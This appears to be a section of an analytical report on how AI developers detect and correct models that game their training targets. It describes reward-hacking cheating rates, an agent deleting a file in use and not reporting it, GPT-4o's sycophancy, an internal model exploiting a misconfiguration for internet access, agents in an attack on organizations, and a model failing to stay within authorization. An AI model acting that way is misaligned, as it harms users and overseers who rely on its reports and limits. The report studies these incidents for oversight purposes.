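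Wang and Huang suggest measuring how strongly an evaluation drives an AI system by comparing its behavior with and without the evaluation. Developers could then directly test an effect that economists can only infer in people. The comparison fails if the system can tell when it is being evaluated, as Volkswagen's cars could during emissions tests.

The most recent comparison comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. In a real office, that would be a small level 3 failure.

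Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

If the test had 125 runs, Astra's 0.8% would be a single run, and its true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. Its lead over the Claude models may therefore be luck, but the gap between the best and worst models can't be. All these developers train on proxies, so training on proxies doesn't seem to make frequent cheating unavoidable. Hanson and Garfinkel can fairly count this as evidence that developers can correct the problem. METR's warning still applies, because an honest model and one that hides its cheating well would both have a low rate of detected cheating. The wide differences between companies also suggest that one developer's fix doesn't carry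 over to the others.

### Withdrawing a bad version

The fastest correction of a gamed target among the cases in this report took less than a week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

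OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users tend to favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Braganza's advice to combine several proxies therefore needs a condition, because an added proxy can make matters worse if it rewards a fault that the others were restraining.

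The checks before release mostly missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and overruled them. The users' approval was a poor check because it depended on the same liking for agreeable answers that had distorted the training.

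By Sunday, April 27, the problem was obvious, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. For people who had gone to ChatGPT for advice, the newer version was level 3 compared with the earlier one, though only for a few days.

The episode supports the view that the harm will be limited. But OpenAI could move quickly because the old version was still available and the flattery was noticeable. A slower drift over ten updates might not have prompted such a quick response. OpenAI later added tests for flattery to its release process. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That is a better proxy than a click, but a system could learn to inflate it too.

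### No property and no office

An AI system owns nothing and holds no position, whereas Larionov could protect the district secretaries whose figures he needed, and the managers at Wells Fargo had careers to defend. A model can't sue a developer that withdraws it. Christiano's later account of his scenario requires AI systems to grow rich together, which they can't do if they can't keep their earnings.

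Kolt points out that the same lack of property makes the usual penalties useless. A fine or a prison sentence deters a manager who values money and freedom, but by default an AI agent values neither. Developers could try to make it value them, but a system that cared about its own wealth would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

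Developers can retrain an AI system instead of punishing it, but most users can't retrain the agents they use. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which site to use or what methods are acceptable. If the agent cheats its customers, the user can stop using it but can't correct it, and may not have the records to find out what it did. Kolt adds that many failures come from incompetence. An agent that misstates a company's refund policy may lack the correct information, in which case better incentives wouldn't help.

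Shutting an agent down can also be expensive once a business depends on it. The system has no property or office, but the people who profit from it have both, and an AI company may be as pleased with a high test score as English ministers were with short waiting times. The system's lack of property therefore reduces the danger from the system itself, but not from its owners.

### How quickly developers responded

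OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack within weeks, announcing on August 18 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. An internal research model then exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to September 2, while earlier press reports gave September 20. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on October 1, after barring internet access during that training. It also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents.

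The second incident came about two months after the first, so the first round of repairs wasn't enough. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. If the activity at the 100 organizations was mostly probing, it is probably level 3 at worst, but a notice to an organization doesn't show how much harm it suffered.

In late September, OpenAI called off the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI said the model fell short at staying within its authorization and at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November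 17, days before OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, planned to go public.

GPT-6.1 Astra has no severity level for the public because OpenAI stopped it before release. OpenAI did this under strong competition, and most of the institutions in this record did much worse. This is among the best evidence for Garfinkel's expectation that developers will notice faults and have reason to fix them. But the delay was short, and the fault would have annoyed paying customers, so the case is weaker evidence that developers will fix faults that hurt only outsiders.

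OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the lasting changes. OpenAI now requires a safety review at each stage from training to public release. It also uses safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for its next use. It monitors every internal use of its leading models that involves tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their confinement. These are the company's descriptions of its own controls, so outsiders still have to establish how well they work.

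The Hugging Face attack looks like the medium-sized failure that Christiano feared might never come, and it did prompt a response. But Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and she wasn't sure there would be another warning in time. She studied the records closely, but her figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. Sienicki and Sienicki note that evidence for one step toward catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole path, and an attack on one company leaves many steps unproven.

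Attempts to find the cause of such incidents are still informal. The Decoder first reported that OpenAI's agents had broken in to steal answers, but METR's investigators later revised that explanation. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. It wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers who can trace the behavior to its causes in training. METR depends on invitations, whereas HMIC could demand records from all 43 police forces. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that they changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on confidential information. It also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
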